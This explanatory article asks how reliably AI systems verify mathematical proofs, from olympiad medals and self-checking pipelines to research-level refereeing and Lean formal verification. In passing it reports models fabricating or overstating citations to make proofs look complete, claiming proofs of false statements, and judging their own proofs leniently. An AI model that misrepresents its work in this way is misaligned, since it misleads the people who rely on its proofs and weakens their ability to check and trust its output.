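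The newsletter The Sizzle reports that OpenAI took no part in the olympiad's arrangement for AI companies and organised its own grading. Google DeepMind used the word "officially" in the title of its announcement. But IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used and whether people had helped.

Some people involved in the olympiad also objected to how companies sought marks. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Marking this way skips the consultation that makes IMO marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post written just after the contest, argues that asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is not official grading.

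The proofs seem to be sound. Both companies published them, and commenters on the coordinator's post who read several of them thought they were complete. It is less clear how each system chose which proofs to submit. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, points out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often write several solutions and pick the strongest themselves. She compares this to a group of students who work separately and hand in only the best answer.

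Both companies' models scored zero on problem 6, but the medals don't show whether their checkers failed. A system can score zero by reporting that it has no proof, which would be a success for the checker, or by submitting a wrong proof that passed its own checks, which would be a failure.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If so, the contest was also a poor test of checking, because it had almost no problems that were slightly too hard for the provers, and those are the problems on which a checker is most likely to accept a wrong proof.

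### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Two Chinese AI systems, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), also scored 42, according to their developers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and that the AI solutions were marked separately. Xiaohongshu said that the contest committee organised the marking and that the rules prohibited people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between solutions.

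The last of these conditions matters most for checking, because the system itself had to choose which proof to submit. Without that condition, a system could write 100 attempts and leave people to find the good one. Before the 2025 contest, Myers (2025) called for the same condition in the Lean community's online chat, along with marking by coordinators who had assessed the students' work on the same problems.

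The evidence for four more reported perfect scores is weaker. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had also scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that Das organised this test himself and that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions, a distinction that much of the press missed.

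| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Graders arranged by OpenAI |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Official, according to Google |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, as reported |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, as reported |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Claude-based agents |

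A language model's verdict can't establish that another language model's proofs deserve full marks without separate evidence that the judge is reliable. A medal might help to show that language models can check proofs reliably, but accepting the result in the last row already requires assuming that they can.

### A system that checks its own work

One gold-level system did publish its method. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used ordinary commercial models and no outside tools. In each version, a single model acted as both prover and verifier. It works as follows:

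1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour and tells it to report partial results if it can't find a full proof.
2. The model reviews and improves its own solution.
3. With a different prompt, the same model acts as verifier and lists the problems it finds in a "bug report".
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in response to the report, and the new version returns to step 3.
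6. The system accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious errors persist.

The second step helps partly because it gives the model more room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, and it almost always used them all on the first attempt. Huang and Yang sampled these first attempts and thought their overall quality was low.

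The verifier's prompt tells it to find problems but not to fix them. It must sort them into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips the steps that rely on the error and checks the independent parts. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion holds and carries on, so a single report can cover the whole proof.

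With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the system solved five of the six problems. (Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) The first solutions to two of the problems used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, but later runs solved both without hints, using more computation. Huang and Yang's main evidence that the proofs are correct is the published proofs.

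Huang and Yang say from experience that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, and that running it a few more times will very likely catch any it does miss. They did not measure its error rates. Dang and colleagues describe a later test in which the verifier accepted many wrong proofs, which gives good reason to doubt these claims.

The system's attempt at problem 6 shows the kind of error that a verifier must catch. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and tiling each row separately takes 4,048 tiles. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system tried to prove that no tiling could use fewer, but it wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left of the uncovered squares in its rows or entirely to the right.

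A 4 × 4 grid is enough to show that this is wrong. Here each letter marks one tile and each dot an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row but to the right of the one in the third. The row-by-row method needs six tiles for this grid, while this tiling uses only five. Huang and Yang explain the mistake in their discussion of problem 6, but they don't say there whether the verifier accepted the proof.

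### Sixty-four checks for every proof

Shao and colleagues also used one model to write and check proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2's contest runs. Their system starts each problem with 64 proofs and reviews each of them 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and selects eight reviews of each, preferring reviews that report a problem. The model writes a revised proof from each proof-review pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

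Experts then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part marks on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 out of 120 |

The first two scores were at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on the Putnam was 90. All three contests ended before DeepSeek released the model, so solutions may have been online during its training.

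The scores are weak evidence of how well the verifier works. Shao and colleagues also report that all the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 reviews, and that on the others, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is better evidence of good checking than the medal because it covers failures as well as successes. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and with only four problems not fully solved, even one would matter.

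### Marks from outside the companies

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests publicly available models on new contests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's results for the 2025 IMO. Two judges marked each solution without knowing which model had written it, using a marking scheme designed to resemble the official one. The judges for an earlier MathArena study, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), were former IMO team members or had reached the last stage of selection for their national team. They practised on three older problems before marking.

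For each answer, the model wrote 32 proofs and chose one by comparing them in a knockout tournament. MathArena repeated this four times per problem and averaged the results.

| Model | Points out of 42 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 |
| o3 | 7.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 2.9 |

None of the models reached the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. Huang and Yang used three of the same models, yet their system solved five problems. (They quote a higher MathArena score for Grok 4, 21.4%, which would be 9 points.) Their system revised its proofs as well as checking them, so checking alone can't explain the improvement.

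One MathArena judge looked briefly at some of the candidate proofs from which the models had chosen, and estimated that without this selection the scores would probably have fallen below 10%. The six models in the table averaged 20%, so they seem to have chosen much better than chance. Some of the rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the chosen ones but contained more factual errors, which suggests that the models didn't simply pick the best-written proof.

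A knockout tournament always produces a winner, even if all 32 proofs are wrong. It tests whether a model can rank proofs, not whether it can recognise when none is good enough. GPT-5 scored zero on problem 2 in all four runs, although the tournament picked a winning proof each time.

MathArena also tested Huang and Yang's system independently on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%.

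### How MathArena grades proofs now

By May 2026, MathArena was marking proofs in three ways, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). For two undergraduate contests, it submitted solutions to the official juries. The Putnam jury knew that a language model had written them, but the Miklós Schweitzer jury did not. For the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, it used its own expert graders. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), three language models proposed the grades, and people then reviewed every solution.

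A newer DeepSeek model, running the search method from DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam contest, good enough for the top three. DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 98% on the 2024 contest, where experts marked its answers for DeepSeek. The problems, the model and the markers all changed, so the drop has no single clear explanation.

GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the USAMO. A year earlier, the best model released before the contest had scored just under 5%. For three of the models, *Beyond Benchmarks* also compares the final grades with the marks each language-model judge proposed on its own.

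| Proofs written by | Grade after human review | All three judges combined | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The combined grades were within a percentage point of the final ones. This agreement may slightly overstate how accurate the combined grades were, because the human reviewers apparently worked from the automatic grades and did not mark the proofs blind.

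All three judges look accurate in the first row, but only GPT-5.4 does in the third. Gemini gave Claude's proofs 19 points too many, and Claude gave its own proofs 12 too many. Grading GPT-5.4's proofs couldn't reveal this leniency because almost all of them were right. A judge that gave every proof full marks without reading it would have overscored GPT-5.4 by less than 5 points and Claude by 53. A medal-winning system's strong proofs may hide its checker's weaknesses in the same way.

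### How much can five correct proofs tell us?

Suppose a system submits five proofs and all of them are correct. Let w be the share of wrong proofs among all those it would accept on similar problems. If the five are a random sample of these, the chance that all five are correct is (1 − w)⁵. To find the highest w that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − w)⁵ = 0.05
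>
> w = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five successes are too few to rule out that as many as 45% of the proofs the system accepts could be wrong, though this doesn't mean that 45% is likely. More successes would lower this limit, but slowly.

| Correct proofs, with no wrong ones | Highest plausible share of wrong proofs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect score in 2026 corresponds to the second row. Ten perfect olympiads in a row, or 60 proofs, would lower the limit to about 5%. DeepSeekMath-V2's 20 solved problems would give it a limit of 14%, but only if no flawed proof of the four remaining problems passed all 64 reviews.

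The calculation generously assumes that the human marks are correct and that each problem is an independent test, although a system that handles one algebra problem well will probably handle the next one well too. It also assumes that nobody chose which of the accepted proofs to submit, and that no wrong proof was accepted for problem 6. If one was, there would be five correct proofs and one wrong one, and the limit would rise from 45% to 58%.

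The result also applies only to problems like those in the contest. On harder problems, more of the drafts and more of the accepted proofs will be flawed.

### Success with and without a good checker

A strong enough prover can win gold with no checking, so a low share of wrong proofs doesn't necessarily mean the checker is good. If 90% of a prover's drafts are correct, a checker that accepts everything will still submit five correct proofs out of five 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

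When most of the drafts are wrong, success is much better evidence. Suppose only 10% of them are correct, and the system submits one of the drafts that its checker accepts. Without any checking, it would get five out of five correct only once in 100,000 tries. If the checker accepts every correct draft and a share f of the flawed ones, then

> share of accepted drafts that are wrong = 0.9f ÷ (0.1 + 0.9f)

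This has to be 45% or less for five successes to be plausible, so f can be at most about 9%. A checker that also rejects some correct drafts would have to reject even more of the flawed ones. A gold medal is therefore real evidence that the checker rejects most flawed drafts on that kind of problem, provided the system selects its own proofs from weak drafts.

The 2025 systems may have been in this position. The MathArena judge thought most of the unselected proofs were very weak, and Huang and Yang thought the same of their system's first attempts. But revision improves the drafts before the final check, and nobody has published how many of the revised drafts were correct. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the success came from the checker.

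Even a checker that accepts just 9% of flawed proofs would be unsafe on harder problems, where it might be given dozens of flawed drafts and no correct one. The medal also wouldn't show how well the system checks proofs by other models, whose mistakes may be quite different from its own.

Recent models can score highly on an olympiad and still claim to prove things that aren't true. MathArena's BrokenArXiv test alters results from new research papers to make them false, then asks a model to prove them. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the USAMO, claimed to prove about 62% of the false statements, and Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove more than 95%. GPT-5.5 did much better, at 28%. A model that checked its own work well would have noticed that many of these arguments failed, though the test doesn't ask models to check a finished proof.

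Medals offer even less evidence about small checkers. Huang and Yang's verifiers were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, all frontier models at the time, and DeepSeekMath-V2 has hundreds of billions of parameters. To find out whether a smaller model could do the same job, someone would have to replace only the verifier and have people grade the proofs that the new system accepts.

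## Do the findings hold for research mathematics, and what does formal checking change?

A competition problem has a known solution, its proof takes a page or two, and many former contestants could mark it. A new research proof usually has no known solution to compare it with and is longer, sometimes hundreds of pages. It can also depend on results in many other papers, and perhaps only a handful of people know the area well enough to judge it.

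AI systems already produce proofs in research mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about points in the plane. In September OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), mathematicians' early enthusiasm has given way to caution.

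### Ten questions and no marking scheme

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, shows how much work it takes to check research proofs. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger works. They had proved every answer in about five pages or less but kept the proofs off the internet so that no model could look them up. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers came out.

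The organisers didn't grade the attempts. A question may have several correct proofs or several counterexamples, so an expert has to judge each answer separately. Participants ran their own systems, discussed the results in an online chat and decided by informal consensus what was correct. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported solving two of the ten problems with AI, but described the solutions as still "under audit". According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

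### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. They tested four systems on ten new problems, whose known proofs took up to eight pages. Technical errors prevented one system from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions. Three experts were recruited for each problem, and the referees met at Harvard for two days in June. At least two referees judged each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

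If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 proofs, or about a day and a half on each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had written nine of its ten solutions in less than six hours, for about $12 each.

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
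| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two grades counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Technical faults during Momus's run may have lowered its results.

A proof with errors could still pass. Referees asked for minor revisions if they were confident that a specialist could fix the problem without anyone checking the correction. They gave the same grade to correct proofs with poor citations. A test like Hard2Verify, where one incorrect step makes a proof invalid, would fail some of these solutions.

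### Errors hidden in citations

The referees often found the routine parts of a solution written out in great detail and the hardest step justified briefly, with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference to another paper. In 13 of the 39 solutions, they found a citation that was wrong, irrelevant or invented.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a geometry problem cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it was attributed to, an earlier one by the mathematician who had set the problem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and the rest of the solution correctly deduced the result from it. A verifier that trusted the citation would have found no error, however good it was at mathematics.

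In another solution, the same model overstated a real result, which gives a property only "almost everywhere", while the proof needed it everywhere. (A function that equals 1 at zero and 0 at every other number is zero almost everywhere, but not everywhere.) Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate.

Even experts sometimes can't determine whether a proof is correct by checking the literature. One solution to a problem on matroids (abstract models of independence) relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature. The referees knew the fact was not there but thought it was probably true. They spent a long time looking for a proof, concluded that it would take substantial work, and then debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

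Olympiad tests are a poor measure of how well a verifier handles such cases. It needs access to the paper to catch the invented theorem, and it has to compare the source's exact wording with what the proof uses to catch the overstated one. A small model with a good search tool might therefore catch more invented theorems than a larger model without one, though First Proof didn't test this.

### Rewriting a proof before checking it

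Dividing a long proof into parts that a verifier can judge separately can make it easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) do this by rewriting the proof as a set of modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, written in ordinary mathematical prose.

Take the flawed proof that x² ≡ 1 (mod n) has exactly two solutions whenever n > 2. Its bad step could become this module:

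> **Premises.** n and x are whole numbers, n > 2, and n divides (x − 1)(x + 1).
>
> **Conclusion.** n divides x − 1 or n divides x + 1.
>
> **Proof.** Immediate.

The verifier now only has to decide whether this conclusion follows from these premises. The conclusion does not follow when n = 8 and x = 3. The truth of the final theorem no longer matters, so the verifier has less reason to excuse the step.

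The full method has five stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Its instructions forbid it to repair the argument, strengthen a claim or add a missing justification. A module may use only the results of earlier modules, which rules out circular arguments.
2. The model compares each module with the original proof and rewrites any that changed the meaning.
3. The model checks each module in a separate call, assuming that the results it takes from other modules are correct.
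4. In a final review, called *calibration*, the model compares the objections with the original proof. It discards those that the rewriting itself created and applies whatever level of strictness the user has chosen.
5. The whole process runs several times, and an error found in any run counts.

In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. The solution later used this to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. Rewriting the solution put the two claims next to each other, and the verifier detected the mismatch.

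Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much text each check requires. Suppose that no premise list, conclusion or argument is longer than L characters, and that modules sit at most D levels deep. An argument of L characters can refer to at most L other modules, and a module inherits premises from at most D levels above it. The text for one check is then at most a constant times

> L × (L + D + 1)

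which doesn't depend on the length of the whole proof. This matters because language models tend to do worse as their input grows. However, the theorem assumes that a faithful rewrite into short modules already exists, and it says nothing about how often the verifier judges a module correctly.

### What the rewriting gained

Barkallah and colleagues first tested the method on Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini at every stage. They compared it with the same model reading the original proof in the usual way. After eight runs, both methods had caught about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

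Splitting up the work doesn't by itself explain the improvement. When the model judged each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view, it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many errors as one ordinary call. Rewriting helped even when the model then checked the whole rewritten proof at once. Without the final review, the method did worse than ordinary checking, so many of the objections to individual modules must have been false alarms.

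The test on research mathematics used 100 papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had later announced a correction to a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. The papers contained 109 known errors. The new method found more of these errors than ordinary checking did and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. But even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several unmatched objections per paper.

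Some of those extra objections may have been right, since authors announce only the errors they know about. But a verifier got credit for naming the right lemma even if its reason was wrong. The corrected versions are also public, so a model could have seen some during training, which would help both methods.

The third test used 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which the referees had described 24 errors. The model was GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, with web search. In one run, the new method found 66% of the errors and ordinary checking found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections matched a real error. Further runs raised the share of errors found by the new method to 71% and barely changed the share found by ordinary checking.

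Barkallah and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to match objections to the errors the referees found. They reviewed eight matches credited to their method and disagreed with two, so a lead of three errors is far from secure. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, which is too few to measure how often either method rejects a valid research proof.

### Can a weaker model do the checking this way?

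Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4 on 35 of the research papers. The new method beat ordinary checking with all three. They conclude that the gains from the method add to those from using a stronger model, but they don't claim that a smaller model with rewriting matches a larger one without it.

It might not, because the smaller model has to rewrite the proof as well as check it. Rewriting a proof without repairing it is hard for models that tend to fill gaps silently, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the study by Naik and colleagues. If the model adds a missing case while rewriting, the error is gone before checking starts and the module passes. A strong model could rewrite the proof for a weak one to check, but Barkallah and colleagues used a single model for every stage, so they did not test this.

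Cost also reduces the appeal. These are the average costs with GPT-5.4 mini:

| | Hard2Verify proof | Research paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checking, one run | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Ordinary checking, eight runs | $0.15 | $0.76 |
| With rewriting, one run | $0.17 | $0.97 |
| With rewriting, eight runs | $1.32 | $7.72 |

On Hard2Verify, just over half the new method's cost came from rewriting the proofs and comparing the rewrites with the originals. One run cost about 17 cents per proof, roughly what Grayzel paid for a Claude Opus 4.7 verdict on an olympiad proof and almost five times the price of a Gemini 3.1 Pro verdict at default effort. The proofs and prompts differed, but a small model used this way is clearly no longer cheap.

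The cost would fall if provers wrote their proofs as modules from the start. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training them to do this, which should be much easier than training them to find correct proofs.

### A verifier with no language model

The verifier for a formal proof is an ordinary program, called the *kernel* in Lean. Lean represents a statement as a type, which is a precise specification, and a proof as an object that must meet that specification. The kernel checks that it does by applying a fixed set of rules.

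In the proof about x² ≡ 1, for example, Lean won't apply the theorem about prime divisors to n without a proof that n is prime, even if the bad step is described as "immediate" or "standard".

The kernel is small and contains no language model, yet it can check a proof from any prover. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects every invalid proof, no matter how many a prover submits.

The kernel establishes only that a formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) stresses that separate evidence is needed to show that the statement captures the intended mathematics.

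A statement is easy to get wrong when translating it into Lean. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim "for any natural numbers a and b, some natural number equals a − b" is false in ordinary mathematics, but its word-for-word translation has a valid Lean proof. The kernel correctly accepts that proof because the formal statement is true under Lean's definition of subtraction.

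A faulty definition can do the same damage and be harder to notice. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof, with no steps left unproved, that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a reader pointed to a line of code whose comment called it a "stub", or placeholder, for the zeta function, the central object in the hypothesis. If the proof uses a placeholder instead of the real function, it establishes nothing about the Riemann hypothesis, even if every step is valid.

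### Who writes the formal proof?

Someone also has to write the formal version. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries still lack much of the language of modern research, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The organisers made a "blueprint" showing every statement and how each depends on the others. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend then volunteered to prove individual pieces.

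Formal checking makes false acceptance very rare, but a valid proof may fail because nobody has managed to translate it into a formal language. A failed translation is therefore weak evidence that the original proof is wrong.

A successful translation doesn't prove that the original text was right either, because the translator may have repaired a gap or found a different argument. This matters for anyone grading the written proof or training a prover on the grade, though not for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

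The difficult work thus moves from checking proofs to translating them into formal language, and strong models increasingly do the translation. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formulated its Navier–Stokes results in Lean. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem, and also reported Lean-verified proofs.

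### Seventeen million lines, checked in a day

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved.

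The library has about 17 million lines, which would take a person about 200 days to read at one line per second without a break. But the next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib (Lean's shared collection of mathematics) certified in a joint statement that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the joint statement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes.

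The reviewers first had to establish that the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched the definition already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that definition a year earlier, so it was not written to suit this proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had not assumed the result, or anything else unproved, as an extra axiom.

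The reviewers then ran other proof checkers in case the kernel itself had faults. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche took about three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mint reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious. This precaution seems sensible whenever a capable AI system has helped write the files.

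The joint statement covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a generalised version for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions, and unwire.hk reports that Sutherland's checks covered that version too.

By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The reservations IBTimes Australia reports are about this lack of understanding, the role of AI and the prize, not whether the proof is correct.

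The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check because mathematicians had long agreed on its meaning and Mathlib already contained a formal version. New research often lacks this advantage. One First Proof problem concerned a geometric object whose definition appeared to be completely new, according to the mathematician who set the problem. He expected understanding that definition to be the main challenge. If a model proved a theorem about the object in Lean, the kernel could check every step, but a person or another model would still have to decide whether the formal definition matched the original.
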